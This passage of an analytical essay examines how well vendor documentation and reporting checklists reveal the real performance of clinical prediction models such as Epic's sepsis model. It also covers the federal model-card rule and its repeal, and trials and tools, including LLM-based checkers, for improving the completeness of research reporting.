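The sepsis model had the best-known shortfall. Its first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains, so every hospital got the same formula. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. According to the figures that Patel and colleagues took from that study, 6.6% of the admissions involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the Michigan team examined, the model caught 33% of these and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. For every 1,000 admissions, that means:

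- 66 patients with sepsis, of whom the model flags 22
- 934 patients without sepsis, of whom the model flags about 159

Only 12% of the alerts would be right, and 44 patients with sepsis would get no alert. Epic disputed the Michigan findings, according to Stanford HAI, but later tests supported them. A second Michigan study found an AUC of 0.62, and Lyons and colleagues found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations, so the model did worse than chance in at least one and as well as Epic had reported in another.

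An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies in the Northwell review mostly covered first-generation models. This is true, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared.

### Whether fuller documents would have revealed the shortfall

Jonathan Lu told Stanford HAI that buyers should be able to call one model better than another "because it meets more of the recommendations from guidelines". The four models that appear in both studies allow a rough test of this idea. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's advantage over chance that disappeared in new patients, the same measure used in the earlier comparison of risk-of-bias ratings.

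| Model | TRIPOD items reported in the brief | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC elsewhere | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 63% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 63% | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 42% to 55% |
| Unplanned readmission | 61% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Patient no-show | 48% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 56% |

The sepsis model and the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, tied for the highest TRIPOD score of the 12. The Deterioration Index kept nearly all of its advantage over chance, while the sepsis model lost about half. A hospital choosing between them by TRIPOD score would have had no reason to prefer the Deterioration Index.

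Some other checklists would have given the Deterioration Index and sepsis briefs different scores. On Model Cards, a template from machine learning research, the Deterioration Index brief scored 66% and the sepsis brief 47%. But the sepsis brief scored slightly higher on the items from PROBAST, and nobody could have known in advance which list to trust. Four models are also far too few to show whether documentation and performance are related. The comparison is even less direct for the readmission and no-show models, because Lu and colleagues scored the briefs for version 2, while Epic's AUCs come from the briefs for version 1.

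Looking at which items each brief omitted would not have helped much either. A perfect checker would have flagged the sepsis brief for lacking a calibration plot and confidence intervals, but it would have flagged all the other briefs for the same reasons.

A fuller brief might still have alerted an expert reader. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons for the first version's poor results:

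- **Antibiotics as a predictor.** A model that uses antibiotic orders may raise the alarm only after the doctor has acted. Anyone who saw a full list of predictors could have spotted this.
- **The definition of sepsis.** Epic compared the predictions with labels that did not come from clinical criteria. A clear definition of the outcome would have shown this too.
- **Differences between hospitals.** The model did not transfer well to new patients, and no description of how Epic built it could have shown by how much.

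An automated tool that checks only whether the brief lists the predictors and defines the outcome would have passed both items, because recognizing antibiotics as a problem requires a judgment about risk of bias.

Even an expert with a perfect document could not have worked out the model's AUC at a particular hospital. The nine hospitals studied by Lyons and colleagues used the same formula, and one brief written for all of them could not have provided a different AUC for each. Epic could have published the range of AUCs as a useful warning, but only after somebody had tested the model at those hospitals.

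### What local testing measures

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method based on decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. By August 2025, the new version was running in 731 hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. The paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for these figures, so some of the evidence on hospital models comes from sources that a document checker does not read.

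The results were much better than for the first version, which ran silently in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site. They also varied a great deal:

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
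| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital has to find out some things for itself, such as the right threshold. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but its staff would have received many more false alarms.

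The number of alerts also determines whether staff can use the model. At Michigan, a nurse would have to deal with 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that an eight-hour pause would cut the total substantially, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The last row of the table depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 69.9% catches about 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory.

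Local testers can also choose the measure that matches how staff will use the model. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers evaluated the model once per hospital visit, but 0.76 when they evaluated every score by whether sepsis developed later in the stay. A vendor could satisfy a reporting item on performance by giving either figure.

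Calibration also needs to be checked on local data, because sepsis rates differ between sites. Before any exclusions, 7.1% of visits in Oregon involved sepsis, compared with 2.2% at MetroHealth. A model that predicts the right number of cases in Oregon will predict about three times the actual number at MetroHealth unless its predictors account for the difference. This can happen even if the model ranks MetroHealth's patients perfectly. A calibration plot from Oregon would look excellent and would not show the error.

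Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run a model silently before using it. The model scores current patients without staff seeing the scores, and analysts later compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. This takes time and skilled people. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them.

A single test also goes out of date, because a model's performance can drift as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Fewer than 10% of the briefs in the study by Lu and colleagues described how to monitor a model's predictions or the data it receives. The four-site study provides little evidence about drift, because the researchers collected their data immediately after each site switched to the new version, and the Emory data covered only two months.

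Using a model can affect the outcomes by which it is judged. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can then make the alert count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version. The study was also not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

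### The federal disclosure rule

American regulators have required some of this documentation for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in late 2023, was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

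Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health technology blog, lists what they cover:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks
- the data behind it
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
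- how someone will maintain and monitor it

The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. A fixed list like this would suit automated checking better than free-form briefs, because a hospital could scan all its tools for missing entries. However, the information goes to users and not to the public, so researchers without access to the software could not run the same scan.

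At the end of 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's summary. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. No one seems to have shown that the attributes led hospitals to choose better models, but the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to end it, so there had been little time to find out.

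The final HTI-5 rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on October 28, 2026. It takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, except for a few amendments that start on January 1, 2027. The final rule is milder overall than the proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. As of early December 2026, the disclosure requirement therefore has only weeks left in force.

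Vendors can keep publishing the same information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it before they buy. Epic wrote model briefs years before the rule existed. After Lu and colleagues released a preprint of their study and discussed it with Epic's data scientists, the company added confidence intervals, its method for filling in missing data and more detail about its algorithms. These additions made the briefs more useful to hospitals, but the better sepsis predictions came from rebuilding the model and retraining it on each hospital's own patients.

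## How authors respond to being checked

Epic added details to its model briefs after outsiders scored them, but one company's reaction is weak evidence of how authors in general respond to a check. Medical journals have studied this with randomised trials, in which some manuscripts got an extra check and others went through the usual process. The researchers measured how complete the published or revised papers were. They did not track patient outcomes, and most of the papers were not about AI.

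### Trials of editorial checks

Many journals require authors to submit a completed checklist showing where in the manuscript each item appears. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), known as IICARus, tested this requirement on animal research, for which ARRIVE is the reporting guideline. The team randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015 to either normal handling or a mandatory checklist. The journal accepted 672, and pairs of assessors who did not know which group a manuscript was in scored each one on 38 parts of the guideline.

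The checklist made almost no difference. The median paper reported 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group, and no paper in either group reported all of them. Only the description of the animals' living conditions, such as lighting and food, improved significantly (74.1% against 52.1%). Authors can usually look up these details in a few minutes. About 19% of papers in each group reported whether the people measuring the results knew which treatment each animal had received, a detail that matters much more for judging bias.

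Authors had little reason to take the requirement seriously, because nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts and authors who ignored two requests still had their papers considered. Of the 332 authors whose papers the journal accepted, 301 returned the checklist, but the journal got very little extra information. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

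Reminding peer reviewers, who might be better placed to notice omissions, did not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which reviewers received an email listing ten important items that authors often leave out. The difference in reporting completeness was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0) for reports of trial results at seven journals and 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) for trial protocols at BMJ Open.

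The clearest success came from giving authors specific feedback. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting of randomised trials*, randomised 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open. For half of them, a PhD student who knew the CONSORT guideline well checked eight important items and listed what was missing, with examples of good reporting. The editor sent this list to the authors with the peer reviews.

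The journal rejected six of the manuscripts after review. Among the 18 that authors revised, those with the extra feedback reported an average of 7.45 of the eight items, compared with 5.90 in the control group. Six of the nine manuscripts in the feedback group reached a perfect score. The difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58) in the main analysis, which also included estimated scores for the rejected manuscripts. It disappeared under the least favourable assumptions about those manuscripts, which include a perfect score for every rejected manuscript in the control group. But no revised control manuscript reached a perfect score unless it had started with one.

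All 24 manuscripts were submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before review they reported on average fewer than five of the eight items. This suggests that the benefit came from someone reading the manuscript and telling the authors what was missing.

The table compares these trials with a later one, in which authors received a writing template. Percentages can be compared only within a row because the teams used different checklists and scoring rules.

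| What the researchers tried | Papers assessed | Items reported with it | Items reported without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors must complete a checklist | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Reviewers get a reminder (trial results) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Reviewers get a reminder (trial protocols) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Authors get a writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% |
| An expert tells authors what is missing | 18 | 93% | 74% |

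The template trial in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates ...* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) was too small to support firm conclusions, because only 37 of the 130 researchers who joined sent in a finished manuscript. In an earlier trial cited by the same team, students wrote more complete reports with a similar aid, but they were working from a published protocol in a supervised session. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials* (2016) found no benefit from a checklist tool that authors received when revising their papers.

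One trial with 24 manuscripts and one expert is weak evidence for specific feedback. Blanco and colleagues also cite an older trial in which a statistician's review against reporting guidelines improved papers less than the researchers had expected. Still, the contrast with the other results makes sense, because a general reminder leaves the author or reviewer to find the gaps, while authors have to answer an editor's letter that lists the missing items.

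The expert took 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items, and few journals could spend that long on every paper. If software produced an equally accurate list, authors might respond to it the same way.

### Prediction studies before and after TRIPOD

No one seems to have run a comparable trial on papers about clinical prediction models. The best available evidence is *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020), a before-and-after comparison of 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017. Average adherence to TRIPOD rose by only two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 7). After 2015, papers in journals that required a completed checklist were no more complete than the others.

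The team also recorded how researchers had built and tested their models, and here the changes were larger:

| Practice | 2012–2014 | 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported calibration | 66% | 87% |
| Presented the full model | 27% | 42% |
| Validated a new model externally in the same paper | 31% | 39% |
| Used multiple imputation for missing data | 38% | 50% |
| Chose predictors by testing each one separately | 67% | 44% |

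Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values, so that the analysis reflects the uncertainty about the missing data. Testing predictors one at a time is a recognised flaw, so the fall in the last row is an improvement.

These figures are about the closest the literature comes to showing that a reporting guideline changes models as well as papers. TRIPOD came with a long document explaining recommended methods, and researchers may have followed its advice. But methods may have been improving anyway, and with so few papers, some of the differences could be due to chance. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues do not attribute the changes to TRIPOD. Because 17 items got worse while 16 improved, a journal that monitored only average adherence would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

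### Authors who use automated checks

No published trial appears to have randomised authors to receive an automated adherence check. The nearest medical evidence comes from BMJ Open, which offers authors an optional check by software from Penelope.ai. From 2018, the software also recommended a reporting guideline and linked to that guideline's checklist on the GoodReports website, where authors could fill it in.

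Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *GoodReports*, found that authors liked the website. Of 267 who answered a question about changes, 74% said they had revised their manuscript after using it. But when the team compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors used a checklist, only five had gained any information in the methods section, and average completeness had risen from 57% to 60%. The survey respondents may have made changes elsewhere in their papers, and people who answer surveys may be unusually keen. Even so, a journal should not rely on authors' own accounts to judge whether a checker works.

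NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires every paper to include a checklist of 15 questions on subjects such as limitations, error bars and access to code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. In a test at the 2024 conference, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues let authors run their paper and draft checklist through the language model GPT-4 before submitting (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). The model commented on each answer and marked it as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

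Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and it recommended improving at least eight of the 15 answers in every one. Of the 63 authors who answered the survey afterwards, about 70% found the feedback useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. They had expected more from it beforehand. Authors described problems in 52 responses. In 20 of these they complained that the feedback was inaccurate, often because the model had overlooked something in the paper, and in 14 that it was too strict.

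Most of the specific changes authors described were to the checklist. Fourteen planned to write fuller justifications for their answers, and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources to the paper. When authors submitted the same paper twice, they changed at least one justification in 39 of 40 cases, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how much the papers changed between submissions, and without a control group they could not tell which changes authors would have made anyway. They also found that authors could pass the assistant's checks without improving the paper.

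### How accurately authors complete their own checklists

Medical AI researchers rarely publish a completed reporting checklist, and those who do often overstate what their papers report. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli (2024), in *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, examined 118 papers that cited CLAIM, the imaging checklist. Seventy mentioned following it in some way but included no completed form, and only 12 included one. The team checked those 12 forms against the papers and could confirm an average of 81% of the claims, and only 57% in the worst form.

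*Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* found similar results in radiomics, a field that builds models from measurements of medical images. Only seven of 117 papers included a completed checklist or quality score, and the median share of confirmed items was again 81%. Authors who scored the quality of their own studies also gave them higher scores than the reviewers did.

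These figures come from a handful of papers whose authors chose to publish their forms. They are probably more careful than average, so a journal that required forms from everyone might get less accurate ones. Some errors are probably honest mistakes. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported ...*, looked at 12 randomised trials and found that half needed a specialised version of the checklist, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one had a form that fully matched the paper on the six items examined. One trial's authors claimed to have reported how they concealed the order of treatments, but wrote only that someone had picked a card blindly.

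Blanco's team suggests that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors. If so, requiring one can do harm, because an editor who trusts it may not look for missing information.

### When software completes the checklist

CheckSupport, the program by Tripathi and colleagues, can take over the form entirely. It runs on the author's own computer, so an unpublished manuscript does not have to go to an outside company. It works in four stages:

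1. It reads the first 2,000 characters of the manuscript and picks a checklist from a fixed list.
2. It generates notes on what each section of the checklist covers and where papers usually give that information.
3. It extracts the relevant passages from the manuscript.
4. It answers each item from those passages, or states that the information is missing, and produces a PDF that the author can submit.

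The program takes 12.5 seconds on average. In the radiology test described earlier, it put 90% of the 100 papers in the right checklist category. The test used published papers, whereas authors would run the program on drafts, which probably have more gaps. Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether using the program led anyone to write a more complete paper.

Authors may not lose much if they no longer have to think about each item, since authors in the PLOS ONE trial completed their forms themselves and their papers hardly improved. A program that marks an item as missing could even be more useful than an author who ticks it out of habit. The outcome depends on what the author does next, and the author can use another language model to add the missing sentence as quickly as the program flagged it.

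Editors could once treat a completed item as evidence of a careful team, because careful researchers were more likely to have the details and to write them down. Suppose that half of all studies come from careful teams, and that 80% of careful teams and 30% of careless ones satisfy a particular item. A paper that satisfies it then has a 73% chance of coming from a careful team. If software raises the two figures to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for any paper. Adherence scores would have risen sharply across the field, but editors could learn almost nothing from them about which studies to trust.

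It is unclear how far this has gone. Language models do not automatically write compliant text. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline for surgical trial abstracts* (2026) cites a study in which abstracts written by GPT were more readable than the originals but satisfied far fewer CONSORT items. Models can do much better when they are given the checklist. Papers that the AI agents wrote from a prompt based on TRIPOD+AI scored 82% with a human evaluator, about twice the typical score for papers written by people in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the scoring methods differed, but it shows that a paper can now score well without a careful human author.

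Readers need the information, whatever the author's motive for including it. If a checker prompts a team to disclose that it excluded 400 patients who had no blood test, a hospital can use that fact even if a language model wrote the sentence and the team added it only to satisfy the journal. The extra details about animals' living conditions in the PLOS ONE trial are useful for the same reason. Full disclosure also gives editors specific claims to verify, such as which hospital the data came from, and a team that names the wrong hospital can face a retraction.

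I find this reply convincing for items that ask for particular facts, such as an algorithm's version or the number of patients with missing data. A language model has no access to these facts unless the authors supply them, and someone could prove an invented answer false. The reply is less convincing for items that general prose can satisfy, because a model can write a plausible paragraph on limitations or fairness for almost any study, and that paragraph may contain nothing a hospital could use or check. Journals that adopt automated checks would therefore do better to ask for numbers, links and names than for discussion.

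### What should follow a failed check

A failed check could lead to anything from a suggestion to the loss of a grant. Stronger consequences give authors more reason to respond, but they make the checker's mistakes more harmful and encourage authors to write to satisfy the software.

| Consequence | Evidence that it improves papers | Cost to the author of a mistaken flag |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before submission | Authors like it, but their papers change little | A few minutes |
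| Return for revision with a list of gaps | A clear improvement in one small trial | A sentence of explanation |
| Rejection | Apparently untested | Months of delay |
| Loss of funding | Apparently untested | Possibly the next study |

Automatic rejection would be hard to defend. None of the 672 papers in the PLOS ONE trial reported everything in the guideline, so a journal that required full adherence would have rejected all of them. A checker's errors would also add up over a long checklist. If it wrongly flags 1% of reported items, and its errors are independent, about 40% of papers that report every item on a 50-item checklist will get at least one false flag.

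Blanco and colleagues also argue that reporting checks should not decide whether a paper is accepted, because authors can usually repair an omission by adding the missing information. Statistical reviewers often find flaws that nobody can repair once the study is over, so it makes sense for their reports to influence acceptance. In Blanco's trial, every team that received the list and an invitation to revise revised their paper on time.

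Returning the paper also separates authors who forgot to mention something from those who have nothing to report. If a team measured calibration, it can add the figures within days. A team that cannot say where its data came from has revealed a much more serious problem than a missing sentence, and the editor can reject the paper for it. An editor has to read the replies, because a checker that only looks for new text would accept any answer.

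By the time authors submit a paper, they can rerun an analysis or share their code, but they cannot easily recruit more patients or change how a hospital recorded the outcome. Funders can act earlier. If a research team knows its next grant depends on reporting an adequate sample size and an external validation, it has a reason to plan for both before collecting data. A funder could also check the protocol and release money only after the team has filled the gaps. The threat of losing funding could also push researchers who have already taken shortcuts to hide them, so a funder would need to audit some of the underlying data and code as well as the papers.
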